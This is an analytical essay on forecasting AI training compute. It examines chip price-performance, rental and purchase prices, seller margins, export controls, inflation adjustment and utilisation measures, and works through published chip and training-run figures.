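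The sales figures are estimates too. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI divides reported revenue by estimated prices, using the company's comments to investors to split revenue between chips. NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

Estimates for in-house chips have changed more. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, and in March it cut its estimate of Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a number. These revisions have little effect on the average because cheap chips make up a small share of spending. Scaling Trainium2 sales back up to the old total would raise the average for the third quarter of 2025 by less than 2%.

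### The spread inside one quarter

Compute per dollar varies widely between buyers. The table breaks down the third quarter of 2025, when the average dollar bought 2.27 times as much compute as it would have if spent on H100s at their 2025 price. The last column applies the level rule to a developer who buys only the chip in that row.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending | Date in the running example, against the average |
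|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 2.0 years later |
| NVIDIA H100/H200 | 0.99 | 7% | 0.9 years later |
| NVIDIA GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.75 | 26% | 0.3 years later |
| Other chips | 1.81 | 13% | 0.2 years later |
| NVIDIA GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.32 | 46% | about the same |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.35 | 2% | 0.7 years earlier |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.84 | 6% | 1.0 year earlier |

The gap between the H20 and the TPU v6e is 18-fold, or three years in the example. That is about four times the difference between the slowest and fastest trends in the 2022 study.

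Part of the in-house chips' lead comes from how they are priced. The series uses what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's margin. The v6e is also a low-cost chip designed mainly for running trained models. Google's training chip of the same period, the TPU v7, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. At an estimated cost to Google of $12,000, it still has about five times the H100's performance per dollar.

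In-house chips could soon change the average considerably. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If chips five times as cost-effective as an H100 had taken another 20% of spending from GB300s at the end of 2025, the average would have been 23% higher, as much as half a year of growth at the fitted rate. But Google has started selling TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI plans to switch *AI Chip Sales* to the average price that all TPU customers pay. That would lower the TPUs' measured price-performance without any change in the hardware.

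### Matching the chips to the forecast

A forecast of the largest training run should count the chips that leading developers train on, but these are hard to identify from published models. New chips have no published models yet, so Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 chips, includes those that manufacturers clearly made for machine learning as well as those that trained a notable model. Developers also leave out which chips they used. Among the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in May 2026, the company's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although DeepSeek reportedly uses them too.

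For a developer who buys from NVIDIA, the current flagship is a reasonable choice for the level. In late 2025, the flagship and the sales-weighted average gave similar results because most spending went to flagships. A year earlier, when Blackwell had only begun to ship, a GB200 gave 34% more compute per dollar than the average purchase, a difference of about four months in the example. For Google, the level should come from TPUs. Google would reach the example's requirement about 0.8 years sooner than a rival with the same budget that buys GB300s.

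Both figures describe new purchases, but developers train on chips they already own. *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If the chips in a run are on average a year old and price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the run gets about 0.6 doublings less compute per dollar than it would on the newest chips. That delays the example's date by four to five months. The delay is constant if the chips' average age is, so it changes the level of the trend but not its slope.

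The sales-weighted average suits questions about the world's total computing capacity, such as how many copies of an AI system companies could run. It is also the best of these measures for an ordinary buyer, though three years of data are a weak basis for a long extrapolation. In the example, reaching a requirement 20 doublings away would mean extending the trend for more than twelve years.

A Chinese developer faces different prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA's B300 gave 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, the best chip in their comparison that NVIDIA could export to China under the 2025 rules. After the US government agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy the H200, the gap fell to 2.57 times. In the example, these gaps delay the date by 1.7 and 1.0 years. With Epoch AI's prices, the gap between the H20 and the GB300 is 7-fold.

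Chinese developers also have options besides exportable chips. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 sold for about $8,500 in 2025 and has about a quarter of an H100's speed, so it scores roughly 0.8 on the table's scale, well above the H20. Yet analysts estimate that Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, so they evidently wanted more than peak speed per dollar. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, and Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in datacenters abroad.

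Export limits can affect how fast price-performance improves as well as its level. The US rules cap TPP, and a chip held under a fixed cap can offer more performance per dollar only by getting cheaper. Between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the H20's performance per dollar barely moved while the world average more than doubled, so the H20 went from a third of the average to a seventh. A forecast for a Chinese developer that applied a fixed discount to the world trend would have missed both this widening gap and its partial reversal when the H200 became available.

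## Choosing the price

Most AI chips have no single list price. For its sales-weighted series, Epoch AI used reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders to estimate what buyers were paying when each chip began to ship in volume. Resellers do advertise prices, and an H100 cost between $25,000 and $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs. An analyst could also use the hourly rent, what the manufacturer spent to make the chip, or the cost of a finished datacenter divided by the number of chips in it.

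### One chip at ten prices

The table applies ten prices to one H100, which performs 989 trillion FP16 operations a second, or 3.56 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The calculation spreads purchase prices over four years of continuous use (35,064 hours). Every figure is peak FLOP per dollar, with no allowance for utilisation.

| Price | Dollars per hour | FLOP per dollar | Date in the running example, against the $30,000 card |
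|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's approximate production cost, $7,600 | 0.22 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 years earlier |
| Card, 2025 transaction price, $26,000 | 0.74 | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.1 years earlier |
| Card, 2023 transaction price, $30,000 | 0.86 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| Share of a finished datacenter, $45,000 | 1.28 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.4 years later |
| The same, with electricity | 1.40 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.5 years later |
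| The same, with a 10% return on capital | 1.74 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.7 years later |
| One-year rental contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.7 years later |
| A round $2 rent | 2.00 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9 years later |
| Hourly cloud rent, September 2026 | 3.28 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 years later |
| Google Cloud's listed hourly rent, July 2026 | 11.06 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 years later |

The $45,000 comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum essay that puts a cluster of 100,000 H100s at $4 billion to $5 billion in total. The discussion below it breaks down a slightly higher figure of $49,000 per chip: $33,800 for the server and the chip inside it, about $10,200 for networking, and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power equipment. Buildings outlast chips, so writing all of this off over four years overstates the cost a little.

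*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 12 cents per chip per hour.

The return on capital costs more than the electricity. Money tied up in a cluster could earn a return elsewhere, and an owner who needs 10% a year has to recover about $14,200 a year for four years to break even on $45,000. That is $1.62 an hour, or $1.74 with electricity. Renters were paying about $1.70 on one-year contracts in October 2025, so either the ownership estimate is slightly high or owners were making very little at the time.

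Large customers pay less than these prices. Epoch AI uses one representative price per chip and acknowledges that real prices vary with the customer and order size, and Cotra's biological anchors report allows for a discount to large buyers. A 20% discount on a $30,000 card raises FLOP per dollar by 25%, which moves the example's date about three months earlier. The same discount cuts the $45,000 total by only 13%, which moves the date about two months earlier.

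### How long the chip lasts

If only the card's price is counted, extending its assumed lifetime from three years to six doubles FLOP per dollar, from 3.1 × 10¹⁸ to 6.2 × 10¹⁸, and moves the example's date by 0.7 years. If the full cost of ownership is counted, the same extension raises FLOP per dollar from 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 2.7 × 10¹⁸ and moves the date by about 0.5 years. The gain is smaller because the owner of a longer-lived chip has money tied up for longer and keeps paying for electricity.

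Published lifetimes cover this whole range and more. Epoch AI's 2023 work on training costs assumed two years. Many cloud companies write chips off over six years. Investors attacked this practice in 2025, and the short seller Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were using it to inflate their profits. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, defends the six-year schedule in its 2026 report *The Great GPU Shortage*. It reports that by March 2026 customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that some renewals run through 2028, six years after the chip's release. That is decent evidence for a six-year life, but it comes from a shortage, when even old chips find buyers.

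Spreading the price evenly also assumes that a chip's fourth year is worth as much as its first. If the value of an hour on the chip instead halves every 2.5 years, matching the example's hardware trend, the first year of a four-year life should account for 36% of the price instead of 25%. A developer who trains on new chips and sells or reassigns them later would then get about 30% less FLOP per dollar than the even split implies, which adds a delay of four to five months in the example.

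### The seller's margin

A company's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after the direct cost of making what it sold. NVIDIA's was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Direct costs were therefore 25.2% of revenue, and applying that share to a $30,000 H100 gives the $7,600 in the table. This is rough because the margin is an average across everything NVIDIA sells and doesn't account for the cost of designing the chips.

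A seller's margin affects measured price-performance even when the chip stays the same. If NVIDIA halved its prices, the same chips would deliver twice the FLOP per dollar. Changes in the margin over time also distort the measured growth rate. If a seller's margin rose from 60% to 75% over three years, its prices would go from 2.5 times cost to 4 times cost, and measured price-performance would grow about 0.23 doublings a year more slowly than the underlying technology.

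NVIDIA expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter. If its costs held steady, a fall to the midpoint, 71.5%, would mean that prices had dropped by about 12%. But a margin also shrinks when costs rise and the seller absorbs part of the increase, and memory costs have risen steeply. A forecaster should therefore check prices before treating a falling margin as evidence that compute has become cheaper.

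Some people expect competition to remove most of the margin eventually. In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, one commenter argues that this would cut the cost of datacenters built on NVIDIA chips by 30% to 60%. A reply accepts 60% as an upper limit and estimates that the saving is worth 2.8 years of progress, assuming that spending has stopped growing and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, and leaving out algorithmic progress. In the running example, where spending and algorithms also grow, a 60% cut would bring the date 0.9 years nearer. Either way, the gain happens once, so it should change the level of a forecast without steepening its trend.

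The choice of price also affects comparisons between Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's chips. On a price-performance scale where an H100 scores 1, the TPU v7 scores about 5 at Google's procurement cost, and NVIDIA's GB300 scores 2.3 at its selling price. Without NVIDIA's margin, the GB300 would score around 9. The two costs still wouldn't be equivalent, because Google's includes its partners' profit, but the comparison suggests that the TPU leads mostly because the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's margin.

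Epoch AI says its method makes TPUs look better than they would at the price an outside buyer would pay. If Google sold the v7 at a 50% margin, the chip would cost $24,000 and score about 2.5, close to the GB300. The procurement cost is still the better price for forecasting what Google itself can train, because it is what Google spends. However, the procurement cost leaves out Google's spending on several generations of chip design.

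### Rents and component prices through 2026

Rental prices are easy to find but hard to compare. H100s rented for $1.38 to $12.29 an hour in July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide. By the level rule, that ninefold range corresponds to about 2.3 years in the example. The lowest prices come from marketplaces and small cloud companies, and the highest from the largest cloud providers' on-demand service, which customers can start and stop by the hour.

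Few large users pay those listed prices. SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals by value run for six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. Providers keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods and change them only when their machines are too empty or too full, so these prices often lag the contract market. For example, the history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the midpoint for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the firm's composite of rental prices across the market slipped from $2.84 to $2.80, so it did not reflect the start of the shortage.

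| Date | What it measures | H100 rent per hour | Peak FP16 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contracts | $3.05 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| April 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.40 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Early August 2026 | Hourly cloud rent | $2.69 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Early September 2026 | Hourly cloud rent | $3.28 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
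| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals from smaller cloud companies | $2.74 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised on-demand rates, median | $3.53 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

The contract prices are midpoints of SemiAnalysis' ranges. The August and September figures come from the trading platform Ornn, as reported in 정's Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The October pair comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which warns against comparing the two directly because their samples and dates differ. The rows do not form one series, and part of the jump from April to September comes from the change of measure. Still, it is clear enough that rents rose. 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026) reported in May that rents had risen 20% for the H100 and 15% for the older A100 during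 2026. By late November the H100 was up nearly 60% on the year, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which cites analysts who think tight credit may explain some of the rise.

SemiAnalysis blames the spring shortage on demand from AI agents and media generation, and says rising memory prices made it worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory, LPDDR5 and DDR5, were heading for four and five times their levels a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra memory cost them. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which left fewer chips to rent.

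Gaming cards became more expensive too. In August, Bendle (2026) attributed the increases to rising video-memory costs in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen another 35% in three months by the fourth quarter. That rise would reduce FLOP per dollar by 26% in a series based on the best-value card at current shop prices, equivalent to almost four months in the example.

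In late November the newest chips were suddenly in oversupply, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese newswire account of that reporting, reports that rents on multi-year contracts for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. The causes it gives are a new US export order that left extra chips in the American market, higher borrowing costs, and delays in building datacenters. Hourly rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

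### What rising rents do to a trend

A price-performance trend based on rents can change within months. At SemiAnalysis' one-year contract prices, the H100's FLOP per dollar grew by 0.34 doublings a year from the first half of 2023 to October 2025, a doubling time of about three years. With data through April 2026, the rate falls to 0.12 doublings a year, a doubling time of almost nine years. In the running example, these rates give waits of 7.5 and 9.0 years, so six more months of data lengthen the forecast wait by a year and a half. A full rent series would shift the forecast less, because this one follows a single chip and leaves out the gains from newer ones.

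However, newer chips help renters less than purchase prices suggest, because a shortage also raises the rents of old chips. In September 2026 Ornn put the B200's rent at $6.75 an hour, about twice the H100's. At the 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FP16 operations a second that *Slowdown After 2028* gives for Blackwell, the B200 gave renters only 23% more FLOP per dollar than the H100. A buyer would get about twice as much FLOP per dollar from Blackwell as from the H100, based on the essay's finished-datacenter costs of $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per Blackwell chip. That is growth of 42% a year if the two generations are two years apart.

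A launch-price series has the opposite weakness because it gives each chip its release price and never changes it. The H100's FLOP per dollar therefore stays constant whether rents double or halve. A shortage affects the series only if a chip launches during it, and that chip's inflated price then stays in the series permanently. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, which began reaching cloud companies in 2026, could add such inflated prices to future datasets.

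For a milestone ten or more years away, purchase prices are the better guide to the slope of the price-performance trend, because rents move with credit, export rules and demand, and most of those movements reverse. A developer who has to rent extra capacity next year should use current rents for the level. Purchase-price trends for whole systems look much like those for chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. This implies that speed per dollar grew 32% a year, which gives almost exactly the 2.5-year doubling time in the example.

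### Correcting for inflation

Epoch AI's sales-weighted series grows 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% a year without correcting for inflation. Inflation of just under 3% a year accounts for the difference. Dividing speed by an uncorrected price slightly understates progress, because part of the apparent rise in chip prices is inflation.

Epoch AI and Our World in Data both use the US Consumer Price Index to adjust for inflation. The index has no October 2025 value because of a government shutdown, so Epoch AI averaged November and December to set the price level for the end of that year. A general index is suitable because it measures what the developer gives up by buying chips. A price index for computers would fall as chips improved, which would cancel the trend the analyst wants to measure.

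The choice of base year barely matters. Our World in Data's chart uses 2024 dollars and Epoch AI's series uses 2025 dollars, and confusing the two shifts the example's date by less than two weeks. The error grows when the base years are far apart. At 2.8% inflation, dollars ten years apart differ in value by about 32%, which shifts the date by three to four months.

### How Epoch AI estimated the cost of training runs

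The spending term in many forecasts comes from estimates of what past training runs cost, and those estimates already contain a price-performance figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 AI systems published between 2009 and 2022. Developers seldom disclose how many chips they used or for how long, so the study starts from the estimated FLOP of each run:

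**cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × replacement time)**

The formula assumes 35% utilisation and replacement after two years, and uses the price reported nearest to each chip's release. It ignores electricity, which the author judged less significant, and everything other than the final training run. Under these assumptions, an H100 at $30,000 gives 7.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, less than a fifth of the figure for the same card running at peak performance for four years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s would cost about $1.4 million by this formula and $240,000 at the four-year peak figure.

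The study estimated price-performance in two ways. The first took the value of Epoch AI's 2022 trend for all GPUs on the date each system came out. The second used the actual NVIDIA GPUs used for 48 of the systems, and it gave costs about twice as high on average. The growth rates in cost were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.44 factors of ten a year, and the study attributes the difference to the second method's smaller sample. It treats the growth rates as more reliable than the dollar amounts, because constant errors in lifetime or utilisation don't affect a growth rate.

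Dates based on the study depend heavily on which spending trend the forecaster extends. The study estimated when a single training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US output in 2021. Extending the trend for all systems gave 2032. The author's best guess was 2040, based on the slower growth among the largest systems, tenfold every five years.

The study treats cloud rents as an upper bound on cost, because cloud companies need to make a profit, and suggests removing NVIDIA's margin to find a lower bound. For an H100, those bounds are about $2 and $0.22 an hour, a ninefold difference. Rents stop being an upper bound when they fall below owners' costs, as may have happened in late 2025. Epoch AI has published newer cost estimates, but the 2023 study shows clearly where each assumption enters the calculation.

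### Matching the price to the spending

The identity multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar. The product is a number of operations only if both figures cover the same costs, include the same sellers' margins and use the same year's money. The table shows four ways the two figures can fail to match and how each changes the running example.

| Spending figure | Price-performance figure | Error in FLOP | Effect on the date |
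|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finished datacenters | Card price alone | 1.5 times too high | 0.4 years too early |
| Rental bills at $2 an hour | Card price over four years | 2.3 times too high | 0.9 years too early |
| Budget of a company that buys GB300s | TPU v7 at Google's cost | 2.2 times too high | 0.8 years too early |
| Growth in current dollars | Growth in constant dollars | 2.8% more each year | 0.2 years too early |

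All four mistakes make the date too early, because each combines a broad or inflated measure of spending with a narrow measure of price. Multiplying Google's own chip budget by NVIDIA's price-performance is the opposite mistake and makes the date too late. The lifetime must also match the measure of spending. If spending means the whole purchase price of a cluster, the calculation should use the length of the training run instead of the chip's lifetime.

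A forecaster can avoid most of the level errors by starting from the known FLOP of a recent large training run and using the spending and price terms only for growth from that point. A constant mismatch, such as leaving out servers in every year, then cancels. It stops cancelling when the ratio between two prices changes, as happened in 2026. One-year H100 rents rose 41% between October 2025 and April 2026, while resellers in July still listed the card at about its 2023 price. A forecast that grew its spending term with rental bills over those months and its price term with card prices would have overstated the growth in compute by about half a doubling.

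## From peak speed to work done

Most of the FLOP-per-dollar figures so far assume that chips always run at peak speed, which no training run comes close to. Forecasters correct for this by multiplying by a utilisation rate, often between a third and a half. But "utilisation" can mean three different quantities, and a forecaster who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of ten.

### One word, three quantities

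Engineers usually use "utilisation" to mean model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the chips' peak speed, measured while the job is running. Cluster operators also track goodput, or productive time, which is the share of total time that a cluster spends on training steps that end up in the finished model. If a cluster crashes and has to repeat two hours of work, those two hours don't count towards goodput, however fast the chips ran. Forecasts about whole companies also need allocation, the share of a company's computing that goes to its largest training run.

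The "GPU utilisation" on a datacenter dashboard records the share of time a chip has any program running, which is different from all of these measures. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), it can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for memory still counts as busy.

The three quantities multiply:

**operations in the run = company's chips × allocation × time × productive time × peak speed × MFU**

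Allocation is usually the smallest of these factors. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 running models for users, so final runs were about 7% of its total compute spending. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will put about 20% of its compute into training runs.

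The spending term in the identity covers only the largest run, so it needs no allocation figure. If that run gets 7% of a company's compute budget, a forecaster who enters the whole budget instead overstates spending on the run 14-fold and, in the running example, gets a date 2.7 years too early.

### Recovering utilisation from a published run

Few AI developers publish enough to check their utilisation, but Reflection did in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. It has 501.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, but uses only 23.4 billion of them on any one token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens.

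1. **Operations needed.** Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, for a total of six. So the run needed 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. **Operations available.** The run used 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16. That makes 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
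3. **Division.** 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.6 × 10²⁵ ≈ 13%.

Reflection reports an MFU of 21% once the run had settled, 18% if the average includes slow periods after restarts, and productive time of 77%. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, which agrees with the calculation to within about a point. The 13% is the right number for a cost forecast, because someone has to pay for all 21.9 days. (Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. Leaving them out raises the figure to 14%.)

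Reflection also kept 8 of the 72 chips in each rack out of the run as spares, which handled lower-priority jobs in the meantime. Counting those chips as part of the run would lower the figure to 11%. A forecaster who used the 21% without adjustment would therefore overstate the work by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, equivalent to six to eight months in the example.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong for unusual models. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts job at NVIDIA for which software reported 54% MFU, making it look like one of the company's most efficient jobs. Counters built into the chips showed 26%. The software had assumed that the experts worked on larger matrices than they did, and a corrected count gave 18%.

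Most training-compute estimates for models without published details work in the other direction, from chip-time to operations. In *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, Epoch AI multiplies chip-time by peak speed and an assumed utilisation, typically 30–50%. For ImageGPT, an early image model from OpenAI, 2,500 V100-days at an assumed 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can. If it had used 30% for Beam, its estimate would have been 2.3 times too high.

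### Why a chip falls short of its peak

Part of the shortfall arises because the datasheet's peak speed assumes the rated clock speed, but heat and power limits slow the clock under load. The H100's peak is 132 processing blocks × 4,096 operations per clock cycle × 1.83 billion cycles a second, or 989 trillion operations a second. In one sustained matrix multiplication, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 1.35 billion cycles a second, 74% of the rated speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites 794.5 trillion operations a second as the fastest achievable speed for matrix multiplication on an H100, 80% of peak. *LLMQ* (2025) found that NVIDIA's L40S reached about three quarters of its advertised speed, although two gaming cards slightly exceeded theirs.

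The arithmetic circuits have to wait for numbers to arrive from memory. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times after fetching it, so they lose little time waiting. The smaller steps between them, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, do only a few operations per number, and the tensor cores sit idle while they run.

Large models also need many chips, which have to exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough figures: synchronising 64 GPUs adds about 10–15% overhead, and dividing a model's layers among four groups of chips adds another 15–25%, because the later groups are idle when a batch starts. Good engineering can run some of the exchange at the same time as the arithmetic. On Beam, one rescaling routine took up so much of each chip that the communication software could not run alongside it. Replacing the routine cut the time per training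 step by 10%.

Failures further reduce the work done. Beam's run restarted 103 times, about once every five hours. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the chips took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed, so a restart took roughly an hour in all. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had recovered. Reflection relaunched the run with its fixes for the last fifth of the training steps, and productive time rose from 73% to 92%. That improvement alone is worth about three months in the example.

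Some workloads also fit the hardware badly. After the main run, Reflection trained Beam on longer sequences, and the median MFU fell to 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Other losses come from mistakes. An NVIDIA robotics lab had left a debugging setting on in a job on 256 H100s, and turning it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

### Why generating text is limited by memory

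A language model answers a question in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which resembles training and keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip reads the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Ma and Patterson (2026) conclude in the Google paper *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that this second phase is inherently memory-bound. Faster arithmetic barely helps if the chip spends most of its time reading from memory.

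Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate that an H100 can do about 591 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, while generating text for one user needs only about two operations per byte with 8-bit parameters. A single user therefore uses about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Operators serve many users together so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. With 4-bit parameters, which need about four operations per byte, roughly 148 users would use an H100's full arithmetic capacity.

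Mixture-of-experts models make this much harder, because users' tokens go to different experts. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so the number of users needed rises 32-fold, to about 4,700. A server with eight H100s has memory for only about 2,200 conversations. Yuan and Long put such a server's MFU at about 0.6% while it generates text. Operators bring MFU back up to 20–25% by spreading the experts over clusters of 96 to 320 chips.

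Yuan and Long argue for one company's memory-heavy chip, and the single-server comparison favors it. But a separate test supports their figure for large clusters. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) tested 96 H100s and measured 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server. By Yuan and Long's formula, that is an MFU of 49% for processing prompts and 21% for generating answers.

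The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. In LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), an H20 server generated 5,700 tokens a second, 26% as many as the H100 server. The H20 test used longer prompts, so the comparison is rough. At the prices used earlier, the H20 offers a third of the H100's peak speed per dollar but a little over half its output tokens per dollar, which helps explain why Chinese companies bought so many.

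Memory bandwidth is not a perfect measure of useful speed either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user generation with small models and found that NVIDIA's inexpensive L4 used 81% of its bandwidth, while the H100 used only 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth, but by these figures it read data only about 3.7 times as fast.

### Measured values

Meta reported an MFU of 38–43% for Llama 3.1, which it trained on H100s in 2024. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) gives 35–45% for well-optimised models while the servers are running, and 80% for the share of time that training servers run. Multiplying the two Uptime Institute figures gives an average of 28–36% of peak, including the time when servers are not running.

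| Work | Chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Training, average across runs (*Deep Ignorance*) | H100 | 56% |
| Training, Llama 3.1 (Meta) | H100 | 38–43% |
| Training, average of 608 jobs (Pedersen and colleagues) | H100 | 25% |
| Training, Beam at steady speed | GB300 | 21% |
| Training, Beam over the whole run | GB300 | 13% |
| Training on 512,000-token sequences, Beam | GB300 | 7.7% |
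| Processing prompts, DeepSeek on 96 chips (LMSYS) | H100 | 49% |
| Generating text, DeepSeek on 96 chips (LMSYS) | H100 | 21% |
| Generating text, DeepSeek-R1 on 8 chips (Yuan and Long) | H100 | 0.6% |

Published figures are probably biased upward, since developers have more reason to report good numbers than bad ones. The 608 jobs are a better guide to ordinary practice because they are production runs, by 26 people in one NVIDIA research group, and range from 8 to 5,888 GPUs. In a separate review of NVIDIA's clusters, Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20%, below the 35–50% they consider healthy.

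There are no good measurements of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, so most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, with roughly four in five of them generating text. This was more than twice the chip-time of its main training run.

Denain and Wu had to assume an MFU for this stage. The main text of their article gives 5–20% and the appendix gives 1–10%, ranges with geometric means of about 10% and 3%. For Beam, 10% would mean 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 1.7 times as many as the main run, while 3% would mean about half as many as the main run. Forecasters can't currently determine from public data how much computation went into a recent model.

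### What utilisation does to a forecast

A constant utilisation rate changes the level of the price-performance trend but not its slope. Raising the rate from one third to one half, as Cotra did when she revised her forecast, multiplies the level by 1.5 and makes the example's date five months earlier. Lowering it from one third to Beam's 13% makes the date a year later. Starting from the known FLOP of a recent run avoids choosing a rate only if the developer counted the operations directly, because a hardware-based estimate already includes an assumed rate.

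A trend in utilisation would change the slope. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year across the 22 models with data, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. Adding that growth to the example shortens the wait from 7.1 to 6.5 years. Epoch AI left it out of its breakdown of compute growth because the sample and the effect were both small. The growth can't last, since a utilisation of one third rising at that rate would pass 100% in less than twelve years.

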